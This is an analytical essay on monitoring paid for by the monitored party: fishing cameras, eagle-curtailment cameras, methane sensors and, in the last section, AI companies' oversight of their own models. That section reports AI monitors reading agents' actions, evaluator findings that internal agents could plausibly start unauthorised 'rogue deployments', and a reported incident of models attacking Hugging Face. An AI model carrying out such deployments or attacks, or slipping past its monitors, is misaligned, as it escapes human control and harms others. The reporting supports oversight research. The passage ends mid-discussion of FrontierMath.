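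The donations and the former job establish a conflict of interest, and the bill's terms suggest that the industry's wishes strongly influenced it. But this falls short of regulatory capture, because the ministry kept filming, kept referring skippers to compliance officers and published figures that embarrassed the industry. The outcome also runs against George Stigler's view that small, organised industries usually beat the scattered public, since a million hobby fishers won, at least for now.

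The reviewing itself would provide better evidence. Bolger expected the agency to review and refer fewer events as skippers' reports improved. That would be sensible, but a regulator that had become too lenient would do the same. If the agency published the share of randomly chosen hauls in which the footage contradicted the skipper, a fall in that share would justify less reviewing. If the share held steady while reviews and referrals fell, the charge of capture would be much harder to dismiss.

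### The herring fee and the Supreme Court

New Zealand's Fisheries Act lets the government set levies, so people there argue mainly about how much the industry should pay. In the United States, Atlantic herring boat owners disputed whether the government could make them pay for at-sea monitors at all. Federal law allowed the fisheries agency to require monitors but didn't explicitly make herring boat owners pay for them.

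Lower courts sided with the agency, relying on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* when it decided the herring dispute in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now have to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, although they can still consider the agency's view. The dispute over the fishing boat fee became famous because the decision affects every federal regulator.

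The Supreme Court did not decide whether the fee was lawful, and the court that upheld it in 2025 could not defer to the agency under *Chevron*. By then the programme was no longer running, and public money had paid for it anyway. A simple precaution for anyone designing a monitoring scheme is to write the power to charge into the law at the start.

Herring crews also knew before each trip whether a monitor would be aboard, so they could fish more carefully on monitored trips. Suppose a boat throws back one tonne of fish on a monitored trip and two on an unmonitored one, and monitors sail on half the trips. The regulator will conclude that the boat discards one tonne a trip, when the true average is 1.5. Adding more boats to the sample would not correct the error. American air-pollution stations that measure only one day in six have the same weakness.

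A camera that films every trip removes that opportunity. The crew has no unmonitored trip on which to behave differently, and the agency can choose which hauls to watch after the boat has landed its fish.

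## Cameras that stop wind turbines for eagles

At some wind farms, AI cameras stop a turbine when an eagle flies towards it, whereas the cameras on New Zealand's fishing boats only record events for someone to check later. The wind farm's operator buys the cameras and decides how readily they stop a turbine. Each stop reduces the electricity the wind farm generates, but a protected bird may die if the cameras miss it.

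A dead eagle can also cost the operator money. One large American company admitted in court that 150 eagles had died at 50 of its wind farms since 2012. Its plea deal required it to pay $29,623 for each eagle its turbines killed over the next five years, according to Brown (2026), *A wind operator with 154 farms in the United States*.

### From a bird to a stopped turbine

Researchers have published several studies of one such system, IdentiFlight, which a company of the same name sells. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines at rates that vary* describes the 47 units at Top of the World, a wind farm in Wyoming. Each unit has a ring of eight fixed wide-angle cameras that detect moving objects. A stereo camera on a swivelling mount then estimates an object's distance and photographs it ten times a second. A trained classifier labels any object within a kilometre as an eagle or not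 and gives a confidence score.

The system decides whether to stop a turbine using two imaginary cylinders around it. For most of the evaluation at Top of the World, their radii were 150 and 350 metres. The system always ordered a stop if an object entered the inner cylinder and it was at least 90% confident that the object was an eagle. Between the two cylinders, it ordered a stop only if the bird was on course to hit the turbine within a set time, at first 10 seconds and later 15. The inner cylinder's radius was 200 metres for the first three weeks, so the change to 150 metres reduced its ground area by 44%.

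The right settings also depend on how quickly the turbine can stop. Turbines at Top of the World could stop in as little as 20 seconds, while those at Manzana, a Californian wind farm, took about 60. An eagle flying at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds and 900 metres in 60, and 900 metres is close to the limit of the cameras' range.

### Fewer false stops, more missed eagles

*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long test of IdentiFlight at Manzana. The system logged its orders to stop turbines but did not carry them out. Raptor biologists labelled its photographs without knowing how it had classified them, and their labels served as the reference. The table gives error rates, calculated from the study's counts, over a period when the vendor changed the software and the equipment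 developed a fault.

| Version of the system | Eagles labelled as something else | Other objects labelled as eagles | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9% | 15% | 85% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Neural network, with faulty lens seals | 35% | 9% | 89% |
| New seals, and an override to catch more eagles | 16% | 23% | 78% |
| Neural network trained on more images, no override | 10% | 16% | 84% |

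The vendor introduced the first neural network mainly to stop the system from mistaking ravens for eagles. It did that, and overall accuracy rose to its highest level, but the share of missed eagles more than tripled. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have called this an improvement, as with the leak detector's higher alarm threshold.

These percentages are based on individual records, which the system made about once a second, so it could mislabel an eagle in one record and recognise it in the next. They also leave out any eagle that the cameras never detected.

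Although the classifier was fairly accurate, most stop orders were mistakes because ravens far outnumbered eagles. The system issued 5,439 orders for other objects and 850 for eagles. Only 13 of the orders were for eagles that entered the space swept by the blades.

The mistaken orders would have stopped turbines for 301 hours in total. At full power, Manzana's 1.5-megawatt turbines would have generated about 450 megawatt-hours in that time, worth $18,000 at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. That is less than the plea deal's price for one dead eagle, although it leaves out wear on the turbines. But an operator can be charged only for deaths that are discovered. If one in four were discovered, the expected penalty would be about $7,400 per dead eagle, and the false stops would cost more than the expected penalty for two.

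Duerr and colleagues note that operators may adjust this balance "according to their own risk tolerance levels". At least one of the study's authors worked for the wind company Avangrid Renewables, which provided access to the site. The study still reported an unflattering result, but a company that buys such systems has its own reasons to publicise false stops.

### The Wyoming evaluation

The California test measured errors but did not count eagle deaths. To find out whether the cameras save eagles, *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths at Top of the World before and after the cameras were installed. It made the same comparison at Campbell Hill, a wind farm 15 kilometres away without such cameras. If eagles became more common across the whole area, deaths should rise there too.

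Searchers looked for carcasses under the turbines, and the researchers corrected the counts for those the searchers probably missed. Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World and rose by 113% at Campbell Hill. If deaths at Top of the World had followed the Campbell Hill trend, they would have risen to 2.13 times their earlier level instead of falling to 0.37 times it. The reduction relative to that trend is about 83% (0.37 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 0.17). The paper reports 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 89%.

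Duke Energy ran both wind farms. The researchers worked for The Peregrine Fund, a charity that protects birds of prey; the US Geological Survey, a federal science agency; and Western EcoSystems Technology, a consulting firm whose employee oversaw the field data. A charitable trust and The Peregrine Fund's donors paid for their follow-up the next year, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022). The researchers declared no conflict of interest. The funding statement doesn't mention Duke or IdentiFlight, but it also doesn't specify who paid for the carcass searches.

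IdentiFlight's chief technology officer welcomed the 2021 study as "independent verification", according to The Peregrine Fund's *Research shows IdentiFlight camera technology greatly reduces wind turbine eagle fatalities*. That seems a fair description of the analysis, but the study depended on Duke for access to both sites.

### The reanalysis and the reply

Two statisticians at the US Geological Survey reached a much less certain result from the same field data. Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, estimated a reduction of 50%, with an interval from −159% to 89%. A reduction of −159% would mean that deaths rose to more than two and a half times their earlier rate. One of the original authors also worked for the Geological Survey, so the dispute was not between industry and its critics. The follow-up used software that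 Huso and Dalthorp had helped to write.

Much of the disagreement is about chance. Searchers found most of the carcasses, so the 2021 study could estimate the number of dead eagles quite precisely. But the number that die each year also varies by chance, and the study compared a four-year average with a single year. In the follow-up, which used a slightly longer period, searchers found 18 carcasses at Top of the World in the four years before the cameras. At that rate, they would have found about six in the 16 and a half months afterwards, but they found two. If the cameras had no effect, the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 5%.

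The 2022 follow-up took this variation into account, left out the year of installation, and compared only the 66 turbines of the same model at each site. It estimated an 85% reduction, but the interval now ran from 12% to 100%. McClure and colleagues acknowledged that their original intervals had been "too precise".

The two teams also disagree about Campbell Hill. Huso and Dalthorp object that the original study assumed, without evidence, that Top of the World would have followed exactly the same trend. They add that the trend depended heavily on the date chosen to separate before from after. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) reply in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* that they had chosen the date in advance and that the reanalysis wrongly ignored Campbell Hill. They say that including it restores meaningful support for the cameras.

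A comparison site is useful, but this one provided very few carcasses. In the follow-up, searchers found seven at Campbell Hill before the change and four afterwards. Without any correction for missed carcasses, the reduction at Top of the World is

1 − (2/18) / (4/7) = 81%.

If just one of the later deaths had occurred at Top of the World instead of Campbell Hill, the figure would have been 61%. Searchers also visited Campbell Hill less often in the later period, every 56 days instead of every 30, and paused in 2020 for health and safety reasons. Fewer searches there would tend to miss deaths and make the cameras look less effective, so the change is not a sign of bias in the cameras' favour, but it does make the correction for missed carcasses less certain.

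Huso and Dalthorp also asked why the original analysis left out seven of the 42 reported deaths. The original researchers replied that people had found those carcasses outside the search areas or by accident. Excluding them is reasonable because the correction for missed carcasses applies only to planned searches.

Huso and Dalthorp were right that the original result was far too precise, but they have the weaker argument about using the comparison site. The cameras probably did reduce deaths at Top of the World, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Because the study compared only one site with cameras to one without, a local change in prey could also have caused part of the difference.

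It is also unclear whether people were already watching for eagles in the "before" period. Top of the World had needed seven full-time employees to spot eagles and radio for turbines to stop, according to Duke's account on CSRwire. If they were working then, the study compared cameras with human spotters and would understate the cameras' benefit over no protection at all.

### What open data made possible

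None of the statistical objections depended on who had paid for the study or supplied access. The funding effect is a reason to check a result when a company was involved, but it can't show that the result is wrong. McClure and colleagues made their data public, so critics could check the calculation instead of arguing about motives.

In July 2026, after the correction, *Eagles Kept Dying At These Wyoming Wind Farms* (Corbett, 2026) still credited the cameras with a cut of "over 80%". Reanalysis also can't supply data on carcasses that nobody found. To learn why eagles still died, outsiders would need the cameras' logs, with the classifier's scores, the settings and the time each turbine took to stop.

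According to the follow-up, changing the code that decides when to stop a turbine could substantially alter the number of eagle deaths. But an operator of another wind farm could cite the Wyoming result while using a smaller cylinder or a higher confidence threshold than the researchers tested.

### Tests since Wyoming

Huso and Dalthorp called for several more years of data from several locations. Duke was already installing the cameras at Campbell Hill in August 2021, according to 3BL Media's *How Duke Energy Is Using Technology to Save Eagles* (2021). Campbell Hill could then no longer serve as a site without cameras, but the installation allowed a second test, because eagle deaths there should have fallen afterward if the cameras work.

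Some newer research is on systems that try to scare eagles away instead of stopping the turbine. In *Wind turbines played audible warnings to approaching eagles*, Perreira (2026) reports that recorded warnings prompted 79% of approaching eagles in California and 61% in Washington State to change course. Some of those eagles might have turned anyway, and a change of course doesn't necessarily mean a death was avoided.

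A trial of one such system, DTBird, included a controlled experiment and used drones to measure how often it missed a target (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Detection and Deterrent System*, 2025). Because testers know the drone's path without relying on the system's own photographs, they could count the kind of miss that the Manzana test left out, though a drone may be easier or harder to detect than an eagle.

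Buyers still have little evidence of how well these systems work. *Bird collisions with wind generators in China* describes performance assessments as "scarce and sometimes proprietary", although researchers have now published standard test protocols. A project in Australia is developing AI cameras to provide more reliable evidence of collisions, according to NSSN's *AI-powered cameras could reveal the true impact of wind turbines on birds* (2026). When searchers find no carcass, the footage could show whether a scavenger took one or no eagle died.

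### Who holds the carcass records?

In the United States, wind companies search for carcasses either voluntarily or because a federal permit requires it. According to *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation* (Hallingstad, Riser-Espinoza and Brown, 2023), dead eagles found by chance can also help researchers estimate the number of deaths. If a wind company's employee finds the bird, the company may be the first to know about a death that could cost it money.

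The US Fish and Wildlife Service also has a limited understanding of how wind power affects eagles when it decides on eagle permits, according to *Modeling the spatial distribution of carcasses of eagles killed by wind turbines* (2023). The agency's website does have some documents from individual sites, such as Three Buttes Windpower's *Campbell Hill Wind Power Eagle Conservation Plan* (2022).

Public access to information about the eagle deaths has been patchy. A federal biologist who had documented deaths declined to tell PBS SoCal which wind farms were involved, because many companies claimed the information was a trade secret. The reporter then found with a quick web search that at least ten of the Wyoming deaths had occurred at Top of the World.

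A competitor could probably learn little from the number of dead eagles under a turbine. The Fish and Wildlife Service could require wind farms, as a condition of their permits, to publish the date and place of each carcass, the dates of the searches and the settings of any cameras. The search dates are essential because without them, readers could not tell whether a wind farm that reported no carcasses had killed no eagles or had stopped searching.

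## Methane sensors bought by gas producers

Methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, is invisible and soon disperses in the wind, so a gas producer that buys its own sensors may hold the only record of a leak. The producer may also be able to charge more for its gas if that record shows very little methane.

### From a reading to a leak rate

Methane can escape from any valve, tank or hatch on a well site, whereas a smokestack monitor measures gas inside a duct. Vendors usually place several fixed sensors around the equipment, though some rely on one laser scanner or infrared camera. *Assessing the progress of the performance of continuous monitoring solutions* (Ilonze, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the vendor's algorithm combines the readings with weather data. The algorithm then infers whether something is leaking, where the leak is and how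 much gas is escaping.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

leak rate = rise in concentration × wind speed × area of the plume.

The plume is the cloud of gas drifting away from the leak, and its area is measured on a slice across the wind. Suppose the methane in that slice averages 1.4 parts per million above background, or about 0.93 milligrams per cubic metre. With a wind of 3 metres per second and an area of 100 square metres, the leak releases 0.93 × 3 × 100, or 279 milligrams a second, which is about 1 kilogram an hour.

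The instruments measure the wind and the concentration at a few points, but the model has to estimate the plume's area. If it estimates 100 square metres and the plume covers 200, the system reports 1 kilogram an hour when the actual rate is 2. A sensor that isn't downwind won't detect the leak, whatever its size.

The detection limit also affects the reported total. Suppose a producer has 100 sites, of which 80 leak 0.5 kilograms an hour and 20 leak 5 kilograms an hour, for a true total of 140 kilograms an hour. A system that can't detect leaks below 1 kilogram an hour misses the 80 smaller ones. If the producer counts them as zero, it reports 100 kilograms an hour, which is 29% too low. If it counts each site where the system found nothing as 0.5 kilograms an hour, half the detection limit, it reports the correct 140.

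Vendors also need a rule for discarding readings, because a passing truck or a neighbour's well can cause a spike. Suppose a site leaks 1 kilogram an hour all day, and a tank vents another 20 kilograms an hour for two hours. The average is 2.7 kilograms an hour. A rule that drops the highest 10% of readings as outliers removes 2.4 hours of data, including all the venting, and the average falls to 1 kilogram an hour.

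### Gas that sells for more

Producers have several reasons to buy sensors. Colorado has required air monitoring at new wells since 2021, and a sensor can find a leak sooner than an occasional inspection would. But the gas saved is rarely worth much. A leak of 1 kilogram an hour wastes about $1,400 of gas a year at an assumed price of $3 per thousand cubic feet.

In 2020 the French utility Engie pulled out of talks over a $7 billion contract for Texan gas after the French government objected to the methane emissions involved. Certifiers offer producers a way to reassure such customers. They monitor or inspect a site, and if its emissions stay below a set level, the producer can sell the gas as "certified" or "responsibly sourced". By late 2022 about a quarter of American gas carried a certificate, according to *Certified Disaster* (Stockman, Rowell and colleagues, 2023), an investigation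 by the campaign groups Earthworks and Oil Change International.

Project Canary, a Denver company that also sold sensors, was one of the main certifiers. Its chief executive at the time, Chris Romer, said certification cost a quarter to half a cent per thousand cubic feet and raised the price of the gas by three to five cents. At a four-cent premium, a site producing 10 million cubic feet a day would earn another $400 a day and pay $25 to $50 for certification. The site would gain roughly $130,000 a year after costs, which it could lose if the sensors found too much methane.

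The gas customer may not want bad news either. A utility that buys certified gas to support a climate claim gains little from learning that the certificate is wrong, whereas an investor who pays for a credit rating loses money if the rating is too generous.

Producers also chose which sites to certify. Romer called the worry about cherry-picking "a legitimate criticism", though he doubted his clients would do it. Some producers hired one certifier for part of their business and a competitor for the rest. Project Canary (2022) told potential customers that the operator would own the proof that its gas was different. A producer with several sets of results could then publicise the best one.

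### What infrared cameras found in Colorado

Between May and November 2022, Earthworks made 77 visits to 30 Colorado oil and gas sites that had fixed sensors. Its staff filmed 22 releases of gas with infrared cameras, which make methane and many other hydrocarbons visible. Stockman and colleagues compared the footage with the readings that the sites' operators sent to the state. They counted a release as detected if a reading passed the operator's alarm threshold or reached four times the sensor's monthly average. By that standard, the sensors detected none of the 22 releases, 14 of which were at sites with Project Canary's Canary-S units.

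In one case, a camera filmed gas drifting from a storage tank towards a residential neighbourhood, and the operator later attributed the release to an open hatch. The site's four sensors had an alarm threshold of 3 parts per million, but the highest reading in the report's table for that event is 0.469.

Poor placement probably explains some of the misses. Noble Energy put its sensors outside a 30-foot sound wall around the drilling rig, under a plan that Project Canary helped write and the state approved. At two other sites, most of the gas appeared to rise over sensors 6 feet above the ground. At another, the gas blew east, where there was no sensor. Project Canary's sites had three or four sensors each, compared with eight in the controlled tests that the company cited.

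Operators proposed their own alarm thresholds, which were usually about ten times higher than ordinary readings. The state's records listed only 11 confirmed events in some 177,000 hourly readings. Some operators then cited their sensors' readings to rebut Earthworks' complaints, treating the rarity of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong.

Project Canary's *Correcting the Record* replies that the Canary-S measures volatile organic compounds, which are other gases that wells give off, and not methane. According to the company, its units recorded an increase in ten of the 14 cases. It says the camera may have filmed steam, exhaust or methane in three others, and the unit probably needed maintenance in the last. The company adds that it had not certified any of the 14 sites and that none sold gas as responsibly sourced.

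The last point matters because it means the investigation didn't test the sensors behind certified gas. The claim about ten increases is less convincing. Readings go up and down anyway, and if each hour had an even chance of showing an increase, ten or more out of 14 would do so by luck about 9% of the time. An increase that sets off no alarm also does little to help people downwind.

Earthworks' evidence has weaknesses of its own. The group campaigns against gas, and it chose sites partly for convenience and because it was already visiting neighbours who had complained. An infrared camera shows that gas is escaping but not how much, so some of the releases may have been too small to deserve an alarm. The fourfold standard was also the investigators' own choice. At the Noble site, one sensor's average reading was about twice its monthly average, and they counted this as a miss. (The gas was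 drifting away from that sensor, so the increase may have had another cause.)

The investigators may also have compared the footage with sensor readings from the wrong hour. The camera filmed the open hatch at about 4:20 pm, but the report's table gives the readings for 3 pm to 4 pm. Another November case has the same mismatch. A camera clock still set to summer time would explain it. Even if the hours were different, the hatch may well have been open during both.

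Stockman and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't be conclusive without more data from the companies and the state. Minute-by-minute readings would settle much of the argument, but Colorado's rule requires only hourly figures. Earthworks' follow-up, *Certified Gaslighting* (2024), drew on 81 surveys in 2023 and found that the monitors still missed nearly all releases. Project Canary called the follow-up's method similarly loose.

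By then the company had parted with Romer and announced a move away from certification, according to Earthworks' *Major Victory Against False Gas Certification*. Earthworks took credit, but the timing alone doesn't show that its report caused the change.

### Releasing gas without telling the vendor

A blind test avoids most of these arguments because the tester knows exactly how much gas escaped. Colorado State University runs such tests at its Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC), a 3.2-hectare site with disused wellheads, tanks and other equipment. Staff release measured amounts of gas from hidden leak points without telling the vendors when, where, how fast or for how long it will flow. The vendors email their systems' findings to the testers in a set format, whereas customers often have to interpret readings on a web dashboard.

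In *Performance of continuous emission monitoring solutions under single-blind controlled testing protocol* (2023), Bell, Ilonze and colleagues tested 11 systems. For most of them, the smallest leak rate they could detect 90% of the time was between 3 and 30 kilograms an hour. In 2023 Ilonze and colleagues tested nine systems, including four from the first test, for 11 weeks. The table shows two systems from each test, identified by the letters the researchers used in place of names.

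| System | Leak rate detected 90% of the time | Releases missed | Reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (first test) | 1.3 kg an hour | 12% | 83% |
| J (first test) | 4.0 kg an hour | 76% | 0% |
| D (second test) | 3.9 kg an hour | 31% | 7% |
| Q (second test) | 11.7 kg an hour | 71% | 38% |

The choice between systems E and J is a more extreme version of the chemical plant's choice between two leak detectors. J suits the producer, while E suits its neighbours. System D did reasonably well on both misses and false reports, so a better system can partly avoid the trade-off. The false reports include duplicates, in which a system reported one leak as two. Only about 2% of D's reports came when no gas was flowing.

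In the second test, single estimates of leak size ranged from about a thirteenth of the true rate to 42 times it. Some of the larger leaks were overestimated by a factor of 18. With an error that size, a system would report a leak of 7.1 kilograms an hour as 128, making it a "super-emitter", the usual term for a source of at least 100 kilograms an hour. Errors partly cancelled out over the whole test, and six of the seven systems that estimated leak sizes came within a factor of two of the true total. That still isn't accurate enough to show that one producer's gas is 20% cleaner than another's.

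The US Department of Energy subsidised the test programme, and vendors also paid to take part. Vendors didn't know what the testers had released, so paying gave them little influence over the results. Bell and colleagues' lead author had a second affiliation at BPX Energy, an oil and gas producer, but the blind design limits the influence of that interest too.

Confidentiality is the bigger problem. Ilonze and colleagues list the nine companies, including Project Canary, but label the results by letter because agreements with the vendors prevented them from matching letters to companies. A vendor with poor results can still advertise that METEC tested its system. Project Canary said its own analysis of a METEC study showed that its system detected 94% of releases. Stockman and colleagues say the company took part in the first test. If that was the study Project Canary analyzed, the figure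 is hard to reconcile with the published results, in which even the best system detected only 88%. The company may have counted detections differently, but a buyer can't check this without knowing its letter. A regulator could require vendors to publish their results under their own names before producers may use their systems to comply with the law.

The tests also leave out much of what happens at a working site. Most releases were steady and lasted for hours, while real leaks often come and go. The largest release was 7.1 kilograms an hour, far below the rate of a super-emitter. Vendors chose the number and position of their sensors, whereas a producer may buy fewer or put them behind a wall. In the second test, systems with more sensors were not reliably more sensitive, but they came from different vendors, so the result doesn't show that a producer can safely halve the number of sensors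 in one system. An inspector could test the actual installation by releasing a known amount of methane from a cylinder at a producer's site without warning.

METEC's newer results are no more reassuring. *Assessing the Performance of Emerging and Existing Continuous Monitoring Solutions* (Cheptonui, Emerson and Ilonze, 2024) extended the blind tests to 13 systems. In another test, by Cheptonui, Levin and Zimmerle, which measured leaks above a baseline of other emissions, every system underestimated the total by between 41% and 82%. One estimated 244 kilograms when the true figure was 1,063. Errors in both directions can cancel out across many sites, but consistent underestimates would make every producer's gas look cleaner than it is.

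### Looking from above

Satellites and aircraft can measure methane without the producer's permission or money, and they have shown that official figures were too low. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has traditionally estimated emissions by counting equipment and multiplying by an average, so ten valves that each typically leak 10 kilograms a year count as 100 kilograms. The estimate stays the same even if someone leaves a hatch open and methane escapes. According to a 2021 study that Stockman and colleagues cite, true emissions from American oil and gas could be 1.5 to 2 times the EPA's estimate.

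A satellite or aircraft sees each site only for seconds or minutes. Satellites need clear skies, and aircraft need suitable air conditions. If an aircraft passes a site four times a year at random, it has about a 7% chance of catching a leak that lasts one week. The same survey can give a good regional estimate, because over thousands of sites it will catch roughly the right share of leaks. Aerial surveys are therefore better at showing that an industry underreports its emissions than at finding which producer is responsible. A producer's own sensors could fill that gap if outsiders could compare the sensors' readings with the survey.

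The people who pay for outside observation also have interests. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, backed the satellite MethaneSAT, which stopped responding in June 2025 after just over a year in orbit. A regulator that relied on this satellite alone would have lost its check on emissions.

### Federal rules in December 2026

Under a 2024 rule, the EPA's Super Emitter Program was to certify third parties to look for super-emitters, then pass their findings to the operators, who would have to investigate. The Trump administration postponed the programme, and EPA (2025) confirmed the delay in December 2025. The delay lasts until 22 January 2027, according to PRIA's *EPA Grants Oil Firms More Time for Pollution Compliance*.

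On 27 October 2026 the agency proposed to abolish the programme. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary and says operators already get timely information from other practices. The legal concerns may have merit, but the argument about operators' information overlooks what the programme would add. Operators choose and pay for many of those other practices, and in METEC's second test even the best system missed 27% of releases. The agency held hearings on 16 and 17 November (EPA, *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry*, 2026), and comments close on 16 December (PRIA, *EPA Proposes Lighter Touch on Industry Gas Reporting Burdens*).

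The official record of emissions is also in doubt. About 8,200 large emitters must report their greenhouse gases each year (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). In September 2025 EPA proposed to end this duty permanently for 46 categories of source (EPA, 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*). Most oil and gas reporting would stop until 2034, according to EPA. The agency moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to October 2026, expecting to decide on the proposal by then. In October it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026).

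Many oil and gas companies have asked the agency to keep the reporting system. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the industry has also privately lobbied to weaken the part that covers its methane. A revision under President Biden changed how companies must calculate their methane emissions. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise four- to tenfold, while another expected an increase of about 16%.

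Edward Maibach, an expert on climate communication, told Santarsiero that oil executives prefer "weak rules they already comply with" to having none. A kinder explanation is that companies need a common record to show foreign customers, who may trust a government's figures more than a certificate the producer paid for. Both explanations could be true, because an exporter benefits most from an official record that customers believe and that keeps its own reported emissions low.

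## AI companies that pay for checks on their own models

Outsiders have no independent way to see what an AI model does inside the company that built it, whereas they can measure a gas producer's methane from an aircraft without permission. The AI company runs the monitors, holds the records and decides which outsiders may see them. A bad result could delay a product, alarm customers or invite regulation.

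Other AI models do much of the monitoring. Staff at these companies use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to write code and run experiments. A monitoring model reads what the agents did, and sometimes their written reasoning, and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. The company pays for the monitoring, supplies the monitor and is itself the party being monitored. It also writes the monitor's instructions, sets the alarm threshold and employs the reviewers. The monitor may belong to the same model family as the agent, and some models grade work more favourably when it carries their maker's name.

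An AI company wants some of its monitors to work, because an agent that deletes code or leaks data harms the company first. Its interest is weaker when most of the harm would fall on others, or when a finding would require it to adopt expensive safeguards.

Companies also invite outside evaluators, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers mostly control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

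### How outside evaluators make their money

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

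Apollo Research, another evaluator, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks clients for a market rate, refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from what it publishes and starts every new project at the strictest level of secrecy. The financial rules prevent a client from openly buying a result, but a disappointed client can still hire someone else next time, a pressure the Gujarat auditors also faced.

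Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. It doesn't need to please a paying client, though the government may have its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. AISI also helps fund METR, so the two organizations' judgments are not entirely independent.

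### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access, since testing a model used only inside the company requires its permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download.

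In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to a pilot assessment by METR of the agents they used internally. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and information about how it monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

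The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But a company could leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its information, without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This may have done little harm, since careful researchers drop weak claims anyway, but it would bias the report if METR dropped weak flattering claims less readily.

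That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

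METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. This time METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, though they still can't check METR's reasoning.

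One disclosed detail shows why outside access is useful. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was true, but a reader could easily have assumed a factor of 1.5.

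METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor powerful enough to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

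Part of this criticism doesn't fit METR's record. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic was expected to revise the report, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers could see what changed after an outsider objected. Gyges has a stronger case about power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

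OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

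A dispute over a mathematics test shows how a payer can weaken confidence in an outside check even if the results are right. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) made up of hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch released a revised version of its paper in which it thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

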